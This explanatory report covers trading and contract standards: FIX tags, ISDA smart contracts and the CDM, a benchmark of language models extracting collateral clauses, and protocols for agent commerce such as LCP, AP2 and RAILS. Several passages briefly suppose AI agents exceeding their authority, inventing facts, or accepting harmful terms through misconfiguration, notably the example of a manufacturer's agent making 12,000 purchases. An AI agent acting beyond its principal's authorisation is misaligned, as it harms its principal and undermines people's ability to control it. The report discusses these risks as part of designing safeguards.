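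Borsa Italiana uses FIX 4.2 "with the exceptions specified in this document". Saxo Bank's *Custom Tags* requires clients to give each order in a trading session a different reference. Even the recovery of lost messages varies. Cboe, an American exchange, accepts requests for all messages after a certain number, but always specifies the number of the last message in its own requests, according to its *Resend Request Message Fields*.

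Rules of engagement resemble the schedule to an ISDA master agreement, since both adapt a common text to a particular relationship. But the two sides negotiate a schedule, whereas a large exchange can publish one set of rules for everyone who wants to connect. A small broker's developers must then adapt their software to each exchange. This brings back some of the work that FIX was supposed to remove, although changing a few fields is much easier than building a separate system.

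Before live trading, firms usually run conformance tests to check whether a client's software follows the rules of engagement. The client might have to place, change and cancel an order, and recover from a broken connection, in a test system with no real money. Interactive Brokers, a large American broker, requires clients who want to use FIX to go through an integration process with its engineers.

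The test system creates a risk, because a test order for a million shares looks much like a real one. FIX therefore has a field (464) that marks a session as a test. The technical specification advises both sides to check that this field matches the system they are using, and warns of financial losses if they do not.

Rules of engagement have traditionally been documents for people to read, so a developer must turn each one into code by hand and may misread it. FIX Orchestra is a standard for writing them in a form that software can read. An exchange's Orchestra file lists the messages, the fields in each and the values that each field may take. A client's software could compare the file with its own settings and find, for example, that the exchange does not accept one of the client's order types. When two firms connect, they can use a field in the first message to identify which version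 of the rules applies.

The FIX Trading Community has been moving its own documentation into the same form, partly to generate technical files automatically from a single source. Its *Current Initiatives* (2026) lists this work as unfinished in March 2026.

Orchestra makes differences between firms easier to find but does not remove them. Two brokers might each have a custom field for urgency with the values "low" and "high". One broker uses "high" to mean it will try to finish the order within ten minutes, and the other within an hour. Software could confirm that the fields match, but a client that switched brokers would still get a different service.

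### Making trade data usable by AI agents

These differences have become a problem for firms that want AI agents to work with trading data. In Global Trading's *FIX targets ‘machine-usable’ execution tags for AI agents*, an asset manager reports spending six months working out what its brokers' tags meant before an agent could use them reliably. Rebecca Healey, who co-leads FIX's AI working group, says the same tag can mean different things from different brokers. Experienced traders learn these differences, but if a firm assumes brokers use tags the same way when it builds a model, "the model falls apart straight from the start".

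The working group began with three existing fields. Tag 29 gives the capacity in which the broker traded, such as for a client or for itself. Tag 30 names the market where the trade took place. Tag 851 shows whether the order added liquidity, by waiting for someone to trade with it, or removed liquidity, by trading at once with a waiting order. An asset manager needs all three to compare brokers fairly, because a broker that waits may get better prices but miss some trades.

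Many brokers did not fill in these fields until asset managers made them a condition of doing business. The co-chair of one of FIX's investment management groups summarises the managers' policy as "no tags, no flow", where flow means orders, and says that uptake is now very high. Fidelity had put much the same pressure on its brokers thirty years earlier. In both cases FIX left adoption voluntary, but brokers that did not adopt the standard risked losing business.

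The working group now wants to extend this approach to new fields that would identify a certified trading algorithm, indicate how urgent an order is, and record whether a machine led the decision and in what capacity. In the longer term, it plans to add fields that record an AI agent's role and intent at each step. A comparison with FIX Trading Community's *Trading & Data FIX Initiatives* (2026) shows that most of this is still a proposal.

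| Work | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tags 29, 30 and 851 | Part of the protocol |
| Guidance on how to use the three tags | Published as recommended practices |
| Guidance on testing trading algorithms | In progress |
| More detailed fields for algorithms' orders and routing | Gap analysis in progress |
| Fields for urgency, certified algorithms and machine-led decisions | Working-group proposal |
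| Fields for an agent's role and intent | Longer-term plan |
| Effects of AI agents on trading workflows | Under review |

A field for machine-led decisions would help an investigator reconstruct what happened after a bad trade. But the firm that uses the agent would fill in the field, and its broker could not easily check the entry. Firms would also need to agree on what counts as machine-led. If an agent proposes an order and a trader approves it in two seconds, one firm might record this as a human decision and another as a machine's. The field also wouldn't show whether the firm had authorised the agent to place that order.

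Hanane Dupouy-Moualil, a trading director who contributes to the working group, suggests starting with a single agent and a narrow task. The agent would read a client's order, interpret the tags and propose one of the firm's own trading strategies. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so she would make the agent reply in a fixed data format. This would stop it from sending something that the trading system can't read, but it could still choose the wrong strategy or enter "sell" when the client wanted to buy.

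### Recommendations to Singapore

The FIX Trading Community has also given a regulator its views on AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes guidelines on managing AI risk that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed for financial firms in November 2025. After the consultation closed, the Community's *FIX recommends regulatory approaches to AI in trading* (2026) set out ten recommendations on 10 February. They concern public rules and do not change the FIX protocol, so a firm can use FIX without following any of them.

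FIX's first recommendation was a common definition of AI in trading. It argues that if each firm writes its own definition, firms and markets will apply the rules inconsistently. FIX also wanted boards to be accountable for whether their AI controls work, not only for having them. It recommended that firms keep detailed inventories of their AI systems and disclose each system's data, test results and limitations in a format that it compares to food labels.

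FIX asked the regulator to build on existing rules where it could, such as the European Union's requirement that firms assess their algorithmic trading systems every year. Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says* reports that another industry association went further, arguing that existing rules, which apply whatever technology a firm uses, were already adaptable enough. FIX instead wanted the regulator to also consider the risk that a failure at one firm spreads to others and the risk that a small change to an AI system has a large effect on its behaviour.

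FIX recommends that firms assess whether retraining an AI model, updating its data or changing its prompt is significant enough to require new approval and testing. This is especially relevant to agents. Suppose a firm changes one line of an agent's instructions from "complete the order quickly" to "keep costs low". The trading software is unchanged and the agent still sends valid FIX messages, so it would pass the same conformance test as before. But it might now wait for a better price while the market moves away, and leave half of a client's order unfilled at the end of the day.

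## Turning derivatives contracts into code

An ISDA contract is prose, whereas a FIX order is data from the moment an asset manager's computer creates it. Somebody therefore has to turn the contract into software before a computer can calculate a payment. On some complex trades, each party writes its own program from the same written formula. ISDA's *Smart Contracts and Distributed Ledger* (2017), written with Linklaters, points out that the two programs may then give different results, so firms often have to keep comparing them.

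A single shared program would avoid this. ISDA's goal is a "smart derivatives contract", a legally binding contract in which a computer performs some of the terms automatically. A program that sends $1 million to a supplier whenever a share price passes $50 wouldn't, on its own, oblige anyone to pay.

### Operational and non-operational clauses

ISDA divides the clauses of a contract into two kinds. Operational clauses specify what to do, such as multiplying three numbers and paying the result, when a particular event happens or a date arrives. Non-operational clauses concern the wider legal relationship. Many of them, such as the duty to value trades in good faith, call for judgement.

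Other clauses contain nothing useful for a computer to do. Section 1(c), which joins all the trades into a single contract, is one of the most important clauses in the master agreement, but ISDA sees no benefit in coding it. A few clauses fall between these and the ones worth coding. For example, each party states that it is "duly organised and validly existing". A computer could check this against a company register, but lawyers would first have to agree on whether "duly organised" and "validly existing" mean different things.

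Payment netting under section 2(c) is an operational clause. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $1 million on one trade, and Bank B owes Bank A $800,000 on another. Both payments are due today in dollars. According to ISDA's 2019 guidelines, a program would have to:

1. recognise that two debts have arisen under different trades
2. check whether the banks chose to net payments across those trades
3. calculate the difference
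4. send $200,000 from Bank A to Bank B, or instruct a payment system to do so
5. record that this payment settles both debts.

Each step is simple, but a program that did only this would sometimes pay money that Bank A could withhold. If Bank B is in default, section 2(a)(iii) lets Bank A hold back its $1 million while Bank B still owes the $800,000. The program therefore has to find out about the default and ask Bank A whether to withhold. If Bank A withholds, the program must calculate interest on the unpaid sum and restart the payment if the default ends. For Firth Rixson's swaps, it would have had to track a suspended debt for more than a decade.

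Finding out about the default may be the hardest part. ISDA doubts that it would be efficient to build a system that constantly checks for insolvency proceedings against a firm in its home country. So even a clause that is mostly arithmetic can depend on facts that are hard to turn into data.

The definition of Close-out Amount, which requires a valuation made in good faith and in a commercially reasonable way, is much harder to code. A programmer could replace this standard with a formula that takes prices from four dealers and averages the middle two. But this is close to the old Market Quotation method, and when AG Financial tried that method in 2009, no dealer bid. The program would need a second rule for when no dealer bids, and a third for when the second gives an absurd price. Eventually somebody would have to judge whether the result was reasonable, as the original clause requires.

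### The objection from good faith

Armitage (2022), in *Neither relational nor discrete*, approaches the problem through relational contract theory, which the legal scholar Ian Macneil helped to develop. The theory places contracts on a spectrum from discrete to relational. Discrete contracts are simple exchanges with precise terms. Relational contracts depend on continuing cooperation because the parties can't plan everything in advance.

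The master agreement's payment clauses are precise, but the English-law version of the 2002 text uses "good faith" 12 times and "commercially reasonable" 11 times. Jeffrey Golden regards the agreement as relational because it provides a framework for years of dealing and is bound to be incomplete.

This leads to an objection to automating such terms at all. Parties agree to act reasonably because they can't foresee every problem, and they trust each other, or a judge, to deal sensibly with the ones they missed. A programmer has to specify in advance what counts as reasonable, so the coded term covers only the problems someone foresaw and loses its purpose. Armitage makes a weaker claim, that some of these standards may never be automatable.

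ISDA imagines a computer scientist replying that lawyers are too fond of ambiguity, and that software already handles complex situations by following literal instructions. This is partly right, because vague wording can hide a disagreement. ISDA quotes an English judge, Lord Wilberforce, who noted that parties sometimes accept wording they interpret differently because they can't reach agreement any other way. Coding the clause would force them to settle their disagreement before signing, although some would then never sign.

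The objection's point about foresight seems stronger than its point about the relationship. Close-out often happens when the other party is bankrupt, so the valuer may have no future business with it to protect. The prospect of a lawsuit is probably a stronger reason to be fair. But the valuer still needs discretion to handle a market that nobody expected. ISDA's *Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2018) reports that the flexible definition of Close-out Amount proved very valuable in the disrupted markets after the financial crisis.

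### Coding only part of the contract

ISDA replies that code and prose can form one contract, as a master agreement and its confirmations do. In the 2018 paper, it proposes two tests for choosing which terms to code. First, a lawyer must be able to confirm that the coded term has the same legal effect as the original. Second, the benefit of coding the term must justify the work.

The first test matters because a bank may hedge a swap written in prose with one written in code, and the two have to match. A good-faith clause fails this test because no lawyer could confirm that a list of logical steps would always match a judge's view of reasonable conduct. The decision to terminate after a default fails the second test. It may depend on the firm's relationship with the defaulting party, its other contracts and the state of unrelated companies, and coding all of that would be an immense task.

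The rule for fixed payments passes both tests. ISDA first rewrites it in a form that lawyers and programmers can both read. In slightly simplified form, it looks like this:

```
IF the parties specified an amount for this date
    pay that amount
ELSE
    pay calculation amount × fixed rate × day-count fraction
```

A lawyer compares this with the legal text, and a programmer compares it with the final code, so neither has to learn the other's job. For the company that pays 6.5% on $100 million, the formula gives $6.5 million if the day-count fraction is one. If the contract divides the actual number of days by 365, the company owes $6,517,808 for a 366-day period, so even this clause needs an accurate calendar to count the days.

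The parties also have to decide what happens if the code and the prose disagree. In what ISDA calls the external model, the code only carries out a contract written in prose, and the prose prevails. In the internal model, the code replaces some of the clauses and is itself part of the contract. The 2018 paper concentrates on the internal model because lawyers and computers can then use the same text. The 2019 guidelines are more cautious and suggest either letting the prose prevail or having lawyers validate the legal effect of the code.

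ISDA would also let either party pause the automatic payments, for example after a default, a coding error or a change in the law. The parties would still owe the money. This right seems necessary, but it weakens one of the main attractions of smart contracts, that nobody can refuse to pay. A firm that was losing money could pause the program and force the other side to sue. ISDA left open whether to put conditions on this right. Even without a pause, a program can't pay from an empty account, and keeping enough cash in the account to cover every possible payment would be too expensive for many trades.

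For some questions of judgement, the parties can let people decide and have the program act on the answer. Programmers call a smart contract's outside source of information an oracle. ISDA suggests the Determinations Committees as an oracle for credit default swaps. Under its 2014 definitions, a committee's ruling already triggers many contracts without notice from either party. A program could wait for the ruling (69 days in the Ardagh case) and then start the payment process.

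### The Common Domain Model

Firms can share code only if their computers describe trades in the same way. The Common Domain Model (CDM) is a shared, machine-readable description of trades, the events that happen to them and the agreements that govern them. ISDA published a first draft in October 2017 and a digital version in June 2018. The CDM is now an open-source project under the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS).

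FIX Orchestra describes the messages a firm accepts, while the CDM describes the trade and what can happen to it over its life. Like FIX, the CDM leaves legal effect to the contract.

The CDM has smaller functions that many products share, instead of a separate booklet of definitions for each type of product. In an interest-rate swap, for example, one function can calculate both the fixed and the floating payments, because both use the same multiplication.

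A reset, which sets the floating rate for a payment, shows how this works. Suppose the company's swap now uses an overnight rate plus two percentage points. A program built on the CDM could proceed as follows:

1. It reads the $100 million notional amount, the name of the benchmark, the two-point addition and the relevant dates from the record of the trade.
2. It collects the published rate for each business day. No rate appears at the weekend, so Friday's rate counts for three days.
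3. It compounds the daily rates. If *r*₁ is the first rate, *n*₁ the number of days it covers and *d* the total number of days, the compounded rate for a dollar swap is (360/*d*) × [(1 + *r*₁*n*₁/360) × (1 + *r*₂*n*₂/360) × … − 1].
4. Suppose the result for the year is 4.2%. The program adds two points, which gives a floating payment of $6.2 million if the day-count fraction is one.
5. It adds the new rate and amount to the trade's history. Another function can then subtract the $6.2 million from the company's fixed payment of $6.5 million, so the company pays the bank $300,000.

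The CDM calls the daily rates observations and the floating payment a derived observation.

Small differences in these steps lead to disputes. Suppose the rate is 4% on Friday and 4.1% on Monday. If the bank's program applies Monday's rate to three days and Friday's to only one, it overstates the interest on $100 million by about $556. The sum is small, but employees at both firms may have to find out why their figures differ, and a large bank has thousands of swaps. A shared function would prevent this mistake but wouldn't help if the published rate was wrong, so the parties still need to agree on who checks the data and who pays for an error.

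In 2018, ISDA described this calculation as highly automatable. Yet according to Markets Media's *ISDA, Tokenovate to Develop Smart Contract Framework in CDM* (2025), resets were still largely manual and inconsistent across firms. Replacing Libor had made the work harder, because many contracts now needed a year of daily rates instead of one published number.

In October 2025, ISDA and the technology company Tokenovate therefore announced a task force within FINOS. The task force plans to build a free library of CDM functions that firms can use in live systems, starting with resets under ISDA's 2021 interest-rate definitions. The announcement gave no completion date. The library's design follows ideas from the 2018 paper. Ciarán McGonagle, who worked on smart contracts at ISDA, is now Tokenovate's chief legal and product officer.

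### Testing language models on collateral agreements

New contracts can use the CDM from the start, but firms also have many old contracts written in prose. In May 2025, ISDA published a test of whether generative AI could convert them. The test covered eight large language models and used a selection of credit support annexes, the documents that govern collateral. The models had to find and interpret five clauses and express them in CDM form.

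Several models were more than 90% accurate when their prompts included information about these annexes, and some scored 100% on simpler clauses. The information included ISDA's classification of documents and its library of clauses, and some prompts also contained worked examples. With or without the information, the models did best on clauses with standard wording, such as those naming the base currency and eligible currencies. The information helped more with clauses whose wording varied.

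ISDA's *Benchmarking Generative AI for CSA Clause Extraction and CDM Representation* adds that larger models were usually better at nuanced legal language. Smaller open-source models also improved with the extra information. That improvement could help a bank that doesn't want to send confidential contracts to an outside company, because the bank can run these smaller models on its own computers.

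The remaining errors came from variations in wording, cross-references within documents and subtle differences between similar clauses. Thresholds and minimum transfer amounts, two of the harder clauses, show why those differences matter. As Armitage explains, a party can demand only the amount above a threshold, but once its claim exceeds the minimum transfer amount it can demand the whole sum. If a bank has a $1.2 million exposure to a client and the contract sets a $1 million threshold, the bank can ask for $200,000 of collateral. If the contract instead sets no threshold and a $1 million minimum transfer amount, the bank can ask for all $1.2 million, so a model that confused the two clauses would get the demand wrong by $1 million.

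An accuracy of 90% also leaves a lot to check. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of five clauses right, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in 59% of agreements. A bank with 1,000 agreements would have about 410 with at least one mistake and wouldn't know which ones. The real number of agreements with mistakes could be lower, because errors probably cluster in difficult documents. Models have also improved since May 2025.

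The test covered reading contracts, so it doesn't show whether a model could apply a standard such as commercial reasonableness. In principle, a language model might do this without the fixed rules that ISDA's 2017 paper described. It could use the available prices to produce an argument that a valuation was reasonable. But unless the parties agreed in advance to accept its answer, as they do with a Determinations Committee, a court might still have to decide.

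ISDA also worked with Arizona State University on a trial system in which a central coordinator divides the extraction task among different AI agents. ISDA says this makes processing more efficient.

### Turning reporting rules into code

ISDA has made more practical progress with regulatory reports than with contracts. Two firms may interpret the same reporting rule differently, so ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) service uses the CDM to turn an interpretation agreed across the industry into code.

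DRR began in 2022, before the CFTC's updated reporting rules took effect. By the spring of 2026 it covered nine sets of rules around the world, and nearly 25 entities were using or testing it, according to ISDA's magazine. The data company LSEG had also built it into TradeAgent, a system for processing OTC derivatives after firms have traded them.

At its annual meeting in April 2026, ISDA announced AI agents to help maintain this code. A translator agent would review new or changed reporting rules and help convert them into code. A traceability tool would show when and why people made coding choices. ISDA also wants agents that can extend the CDM from plain-language instructions. DRR was live at the time, but the agents were still in development.

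The translator could save a lot of work, since regulators change their rules often and each change may require new code. But firms would still have to agree that it had interpreted a rule correctly. If the agent misread which trades a rule covered and nobody noticed, every firm using the code could file the same wrong report. The traceability tool would make it easier to find where the mistake began, if the agent had explained its choice accurately.

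## The Legal Context Protocol and other first standards for agent agreements

ISDA's agents work on contracts and rules that people have already written. An agent that buys something usually has to accept the seller's terms itself, often without anyone reading them. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, imagines a company buying a dataset from a supplier in India. Their agents close the deal in seconds. A few days later the buyer finds that half the files are corrupt and wants its money back. It has a record of the payment but doesn't know which terms applied, whether the supplier has changed them since, or which country's law governs the sale.

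When people make a deal, they leave evidence without trying, such as emails, drafts and colleagues' memories of what the two sides said. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) argues that AI agents may leave only partial records, or records that differ between the two sides. On 24 June 2026 the AAA and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) to give agents' transactions a reliable record of their terms.

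### One purchase from start to finish

*The Standard*, part of a pre-launch draft from the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), requires a seller only to put a small file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to its terms. The terms must be a separate file that an agent can download, not a section of a web page.

The most important option is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If the seller changes even a comma in the terms, the same calculation gives a completely different code.

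In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a company's agent buys from an online service. Its largest purchase is a year's plan with a minimum spend of $25,000. If the seller uses all the main options, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the seller's file. It finds the link to the terms, their hash, a demand for a signature and the name of a set of arbitration rules.
2. It downloads the terms, calculates the hash itself and checks that the two codes match.
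3. It compares the terms with its principal's policy. The policy accepts American, European and British law and three sets of arbitration rules, and insists on a returns process and a legal contact.
4. The policy lets the agent sign alone only for purchases below $10,000, so a person reads the terms and approves the deal.
5. The agent signs a digital record of the hash, the details of the purchase and the time. The seller checks the signature and sends a receipt with the same hash.
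6. The buyer pays, and the payment record includes the hash. Both sides keep a copy of the terms.
7. If something goes wrong, the buyer files a dispute through the contact in the seller's file. The arbitrator can recalculate the hash to confirm which terms applied.

Suppose the service then fails for two weeks. The original terms promised a refund in that case, but the version now on the seller's website offers only credit towards future use. The buyer produces its copy of the original terms, and the hash matches the one in the payment record. The seller can no longer claim that the new version applied.

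The buyer needs to have kept that copy, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. This is especially important for terms that a seller writes for a single customer, because the seller can send these through a temporary link under the Legal Context Protocol's *Private and Custom Terms*.

A seller could change its terms after the agent reads them but before it pays. Four Pillars explains that LCP therefore recommends putting the hash in the seller's offer, not only on the receipt. The Legal Context Protocol's *x402 Integration* describes how a seller using x402, a payment protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare, can include the hash in its payment request.

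For cheap purchases, the buyer may accept terms without a hash or signature, which leaves its own copy as its only evidence of what they were. The Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* treat an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead as having consented, and cite American and European law on online contracts. This seems too confident. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, doubts that legal practices built around people clicking on a website will carry over to dealings between agents.

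PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that LCP halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the AAA describes LCP as an audit trail that cannot block or slow a payment. In the example purchase, the $10,000 limit comes from the buyer's own policy. If a buyer adopts LCP without writing such a policy, it gets a good record of its agent's purchases, but LCP does not stop the bad ones.

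### What LCP leaves out

The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* sets out four questions that a dispute over an agent's purchase may raise: who is behind the action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. LCP mainly answers the third question. McCormack says LCP does nothing about an agent that invents a fact or exceeds its authority.

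In the example purchase, the seller can tell from the signature that somebody used the buyer's key, but not whether the agent had permission to use it for this deal. The policy that limits the agent stays in the buyer's records. The buyer can produce it in a later dispute, but the seller can't check it before the deal.

LCP also doesn't make a contract enforceable. Sellers can publish their terms without naming a dispute process, though McCormack would advise them to include one.

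A paper by McCormack and David Hoffman, a law professor, gives an example of how much this leaves unsettled. A manufacturer misconfigures its purchasing agent, and the agent accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer cover a supplier's losses even when the supplier is at fault. Over one weekend the agent makes 12,000 purchases on such terms from hundreds of suppliers. On Monday the manufacturer's staff accept the goods and pay the invoices without noticing the clause. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal that accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal, with notice of its terms, can become bound by it.

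With LCP, nobody would have to argue about what the 12,000 contracts said. This would prevent a great deal of litigation, but the suppliers would benefit at least as much as the manufacturer, because they would have perfect evidence of a clause in their favour. They might also argue that the manufacturer had notice of the terms because its agent had downloaded them, though a court would still have to decide whether an agent's download counts as notice to its principal.

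According to Consumer Finance Monitor, McCormack and Hoffman think mistakes repeated across thousands of transactions may lead to class actions. They also expect arbitration to matter more as agents use payment systems that cannot reverse payments, including some based on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency).

Arbitration makes little sense for small purchases, though. If an agent pays $10 for one use of an online service and gets nothing, the filing fee would exceed the loss. For these purchases, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests having a third party check delivery before or around payment, and for large ones it suggests escrow. LCP lets parties link to these services but doesn't provide them.

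### Who runs LCP, and who uses it

The AAA and Integra Ledger maintain LCP together. Integra created the protocol and, according to the Legal Context Protocol website, also provides software that connects LCP to other protocols. LCP is free to use, but Integra could gain if many companies wanted help with it.

The Agent Legal Context, apparently a forerunner of LCP, gave Integra a more central role. Its *Discovery* page required three fields in the seller's file, including the address of a service that held the legal record, and the sample address belonged to Integra. LCP requires only the link to the terms, so a seller can adopt it without dealing with Integra. The two maintainers plan to hand LCP to a neutral body, probably the Linux Foundation, but apparently had not done so by early October 2026.

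The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists seventeen founding contributors, including Google, IBM, the retailer Wayfair and seven organisations behind blockchain networks. In their statements, they mostly praise the idea. The automation company UiPath, for example, looks forward to "exploring its application". The AAA cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will handle more than $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028, but that figure covers the whole market. Nobody seems to have published a count of sellers or transactions that use LCP.

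Four Pillars is doubtful about LCP's adoption, although it discloses that it may hold assets connected with the protocols it covers. It notes that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run some of the largest commerce protocols for agents, are not among LCP's founders. Two rival protocols already have a field for a link to the seller's terms, so their owners could add a hash without using LCP. Sellers also have little reason to adopt LCP soon, because it helps only in a dispute and nobody punishes those that ignore it.

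Brokers were similarly reluctant to adopt FIX until large asset managers asked for it. A big corporate buyer could put the same pressure on sellers by telling its agents to avoid those without an LCP file. This would be easy because the policy in the worked purchase already has a setting for the minimum LCP level the buyer will accept. No large buyer appears to have announced such a rule.

The AAA has its own reasons to want LCP to succeed. It charges fees to administer arbitrations, and McCormack says she came to the project by asking what new disputes agents would cause and whether her arbitrators would be ready for them. She calls the AAA "just a convener" and considers it a credible neutral because it is a nonprofit with no commercial stake in the volume of transactions. This is only partly convincing, since more transactions will probably mean more disputes, some of which could go to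 the AAA.

The design does limit the conflict. A seller can name any arbitration body or none, and the buyer's policy in the example purchase also accepts the rules of two of the AAA's competitors. But the seller in that example names the AAA's rules, and developers often copy examples. Unlike a dealer on a Determinations Committee, the AAA would have no financial stake in who wins. It would still have an incentive to attract sellers, because they choose the forum, and buyers may reasonably worry about that.

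In September, the National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* reported that the AAA had already recruited 37 lawyers to develop guidance on topics including AI-based evidence and automated transactions.

### Messages and proof of authority

LCP depends on other protocols to carry messages, such as MCP between an agent and its tools, and A2A between agents. Under A2A, an agent reads another agent's Agent Card, which describes what that agent can do, then sends it a task and receives progress reports and results.

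Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, explain that A2A agents don't have to reveal their plans, tools or instructions. This lets rival companies' agents cooperate without exposing trade secrets, but it also makes it harder to find out which agent caused a failure and who should pay. Xiong and colleagues think companies will need fuller logs than A2A guarantees.

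The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is considering its own protocols for agent communication. In non-binding votes at a meeting on 23 July 2026, participants favoured a working group on the subject by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to draft minutes from the IETF (2026). One participant asked whether the work would identify agents' owners for the purpose of legal liability. Another pointed out that an agent's credentials expire, and asked how anyone could later establish who had been responsible for it. The minutes record no answer to either question.

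Two payment standards deal with authority more directly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. The Legal Context Protocol's *AP2* page describes two main ways to give permission for a purchase. A user who is present signs the exact contents of the shopping cart, and the merchant also signs, guaranteeing delivery and the conditions for a refund. A user who will be away instead signs a set of limits, such as a maximum price, a type of merchant and an expiry date. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to work alongside AP2, also records what a user has authorised.

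In the earlier purchase, a mandate with a $10,000 limit could have shown the seller that the agent had no authority to commit $25,000. Such mandates would fill a large gap in LCP, but they would not help a user whose agent stays within its limits and chooses badly. As PYMNTS puts it, someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes.

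On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for passkeys (a replacement for passwords), announced that Google and Mastercard had contributed the two standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop them. OpenAI, which stayed out of LCP's launch, helps chair a related group on how users delegate tasks to agents. FIDO may therefore bring the largest companies together more easily than LCP, though so far it has promised specifications, not contract terms.

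### Model terms for automated contracting

The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, are writing contract terms for businesses whose automated systems deal with each other. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft, published on 28 May, that the Institute had not yet approved. Of all the agent standards, it is the closest to the ISDA Master Agreement. Two firms can sign one framework agreement containing the terms, which then govern every later deal between their systems. An online marketplace can also put the terms in its conditions for users.

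ISDA wrote its contract first and then asked legislators to support it. For agent agreements, draft legislation came first, when UNCITRAL adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. Countries may take years to enact it, so the two drafters want to give firms much of the same effect by contract in the meantime.

The firms first decide which systems they may use. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. If a firm uses one that doesn't qualify, the draft offers three possible consequences: the contract doesn't cover what the system did, the firm is in breach, or the firm is bound by the system's actions and has to compensate the other side for any loss.

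The draft also offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice between them can affect whether a firm is responsible for what its system did. For example, a contract might allow orders of up to $10,000 while the buyer has told its agent to stay below $5,000. If the agent orders goods for $7,000, the order is within the contract's limit but above the buyer's.

- If the contract's limits are the test, the order is expected, and the buyer probably has to pay.
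- If the user's own settings are the test, the order is probably unexpected.
- If the test is what the parties could reasonably expect, the answer depends on the kind of system and what they agreed to use it for.

The seller has good reason to prefer the contract's limits because it can't see the buyer's settings. If those settings applied instead, a buyer that regretted an order might cite a limit the seller had never heard of.

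Both firms also promise not to challenge a contract merely because no human supervised the system that made it, though they can still challenge it on other grounds. The drafters acknowledge that a contract term cannot settle whether a contract is legally valid. ISDA had the same problem with close-out netting.

### A design for checking whether an agent did its job

An agent can have permission to buy something, pay an honest seller and receive exactly what it ordered, and still have ordered the wrong thing. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), who both work for the Canadian company Evolutionairy AI, argue that the existing protocols have no neutral way to decide whether an agent did what its principal wanted. Their paper, *RAILS*, describes a research design called Real-Time Agent Integrity & Ledger Settlement (RAILS).

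One of their examples is an agent that decides a $40,000 part meets a specification and releases the payment. Under RAILS, such a purchase might go like this:

1. The parties sign a precise statement of the task. It includes the specification, the evidence they will need, and the weakest type of evidence that can justify a payment. Here they insist on evidence from an independent source.
2. After delivery, the agent submits its own report. A laboratory submits a test result directly.
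3. Several verifiers examine the evidence separately. A simple program checks the price, a language model compares the part with the specification, and a person can review a difficult case. Each gives a verdict, its confidence and the evidence it relied on.
4. RAILS combines the verdicts and gives more weight to those that rest on stronger evidence. If the language model relied only on the agent's report, its verdict cannot release the $40,000, however confident it is.
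5. RAILS issues a decision on whether the agent succeeded, who was at fault and how large the loss was. It then tells a payment or escrow system what to do.
6. The settlement stays provisional until conditions such as the end of an appeal period are met, and then becomes final.

RAILS also keeps a record of how reliable each agent has been, which affects the checks on its later work.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan note that language models are poor judges on their own, because they can favour longer answers or their own style, and clever arguments can mislead them. The verification step requires independent evidence, which limits the damage from a model's confident mistakes.

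Their "soundness" guarantee covers only the type of evidence behind a payment. A forged or careless laboratory report could meet the standard and still lead to the wrong result. The parties must also choose the standard in advance, and a powerful buyer or seller might insist on one that suits it. If several verifiers use the same language model, they may all make the same mistake.

The word "clearing" could mislead readers who know finance. Unlike a clearing house, RAILS would only decide whether somebody owes money and leave others to hold or guarantee it. This makes it more like a Determinations Committee. But rules about evidence would not have settled a case like Ardagh's, which depended on the wording of a clause.

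### How the agent standards compare with the financial ones

Each agent standard in the table comes just before its nearest financial counterpart. "Empty" means that the standard itself appears to provide nothing under that heading, though the parties may find something elsewhere.

| Standard | Message format | Proof of authority | Contract terms | Default remedy | Dispute forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
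| A2A and MCP | Tasks and tool requests | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| FIX | Orders and trade reports | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Signed mandates | Signed limits on the agent | Refund conditions in some mandates | Refunds in some cases | Empty |
| ISDA statement of power to sign | Empty | The party's own word | One term of the master agreement | A false statement is an event of default | Empty |
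| LCP | File at a fixed address | Empty | Link to the seller's terms, with optional hash | Optional link to a returns process | Optional |
| ISDA trade confirmation | Empty | Empty | Details of one trade | Empty | Empty |
| Draft model terms | Firms can attach a specification | Promises about systems and settings | Terms for a framework agreement | Compensation under one option | The wider contract can name one |
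| ISDA Master Agreement | Empty | The party's own word | Terms for all trades | Close-out netting | Chosen courts, or arbitration |
| RAILS | Structured tasks and evidence | Accepts mandates as evidence | Signed statement of the task | Refunds and penalties | Panel of verifiers |
| Determinations Committees | Empty | Empty | Rulings on CDS terms | Auction sets the payout | Committee, then outside reviewers |

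FIX has as many empty cells as A2A and MCP, but firms that trade through FIX already have client agreements and exchange rules that cover the rest. An ISDA confirmation likewise relies on the master agreement that governs it. Two agents from unrelated companies may have no similar agreements or rules.

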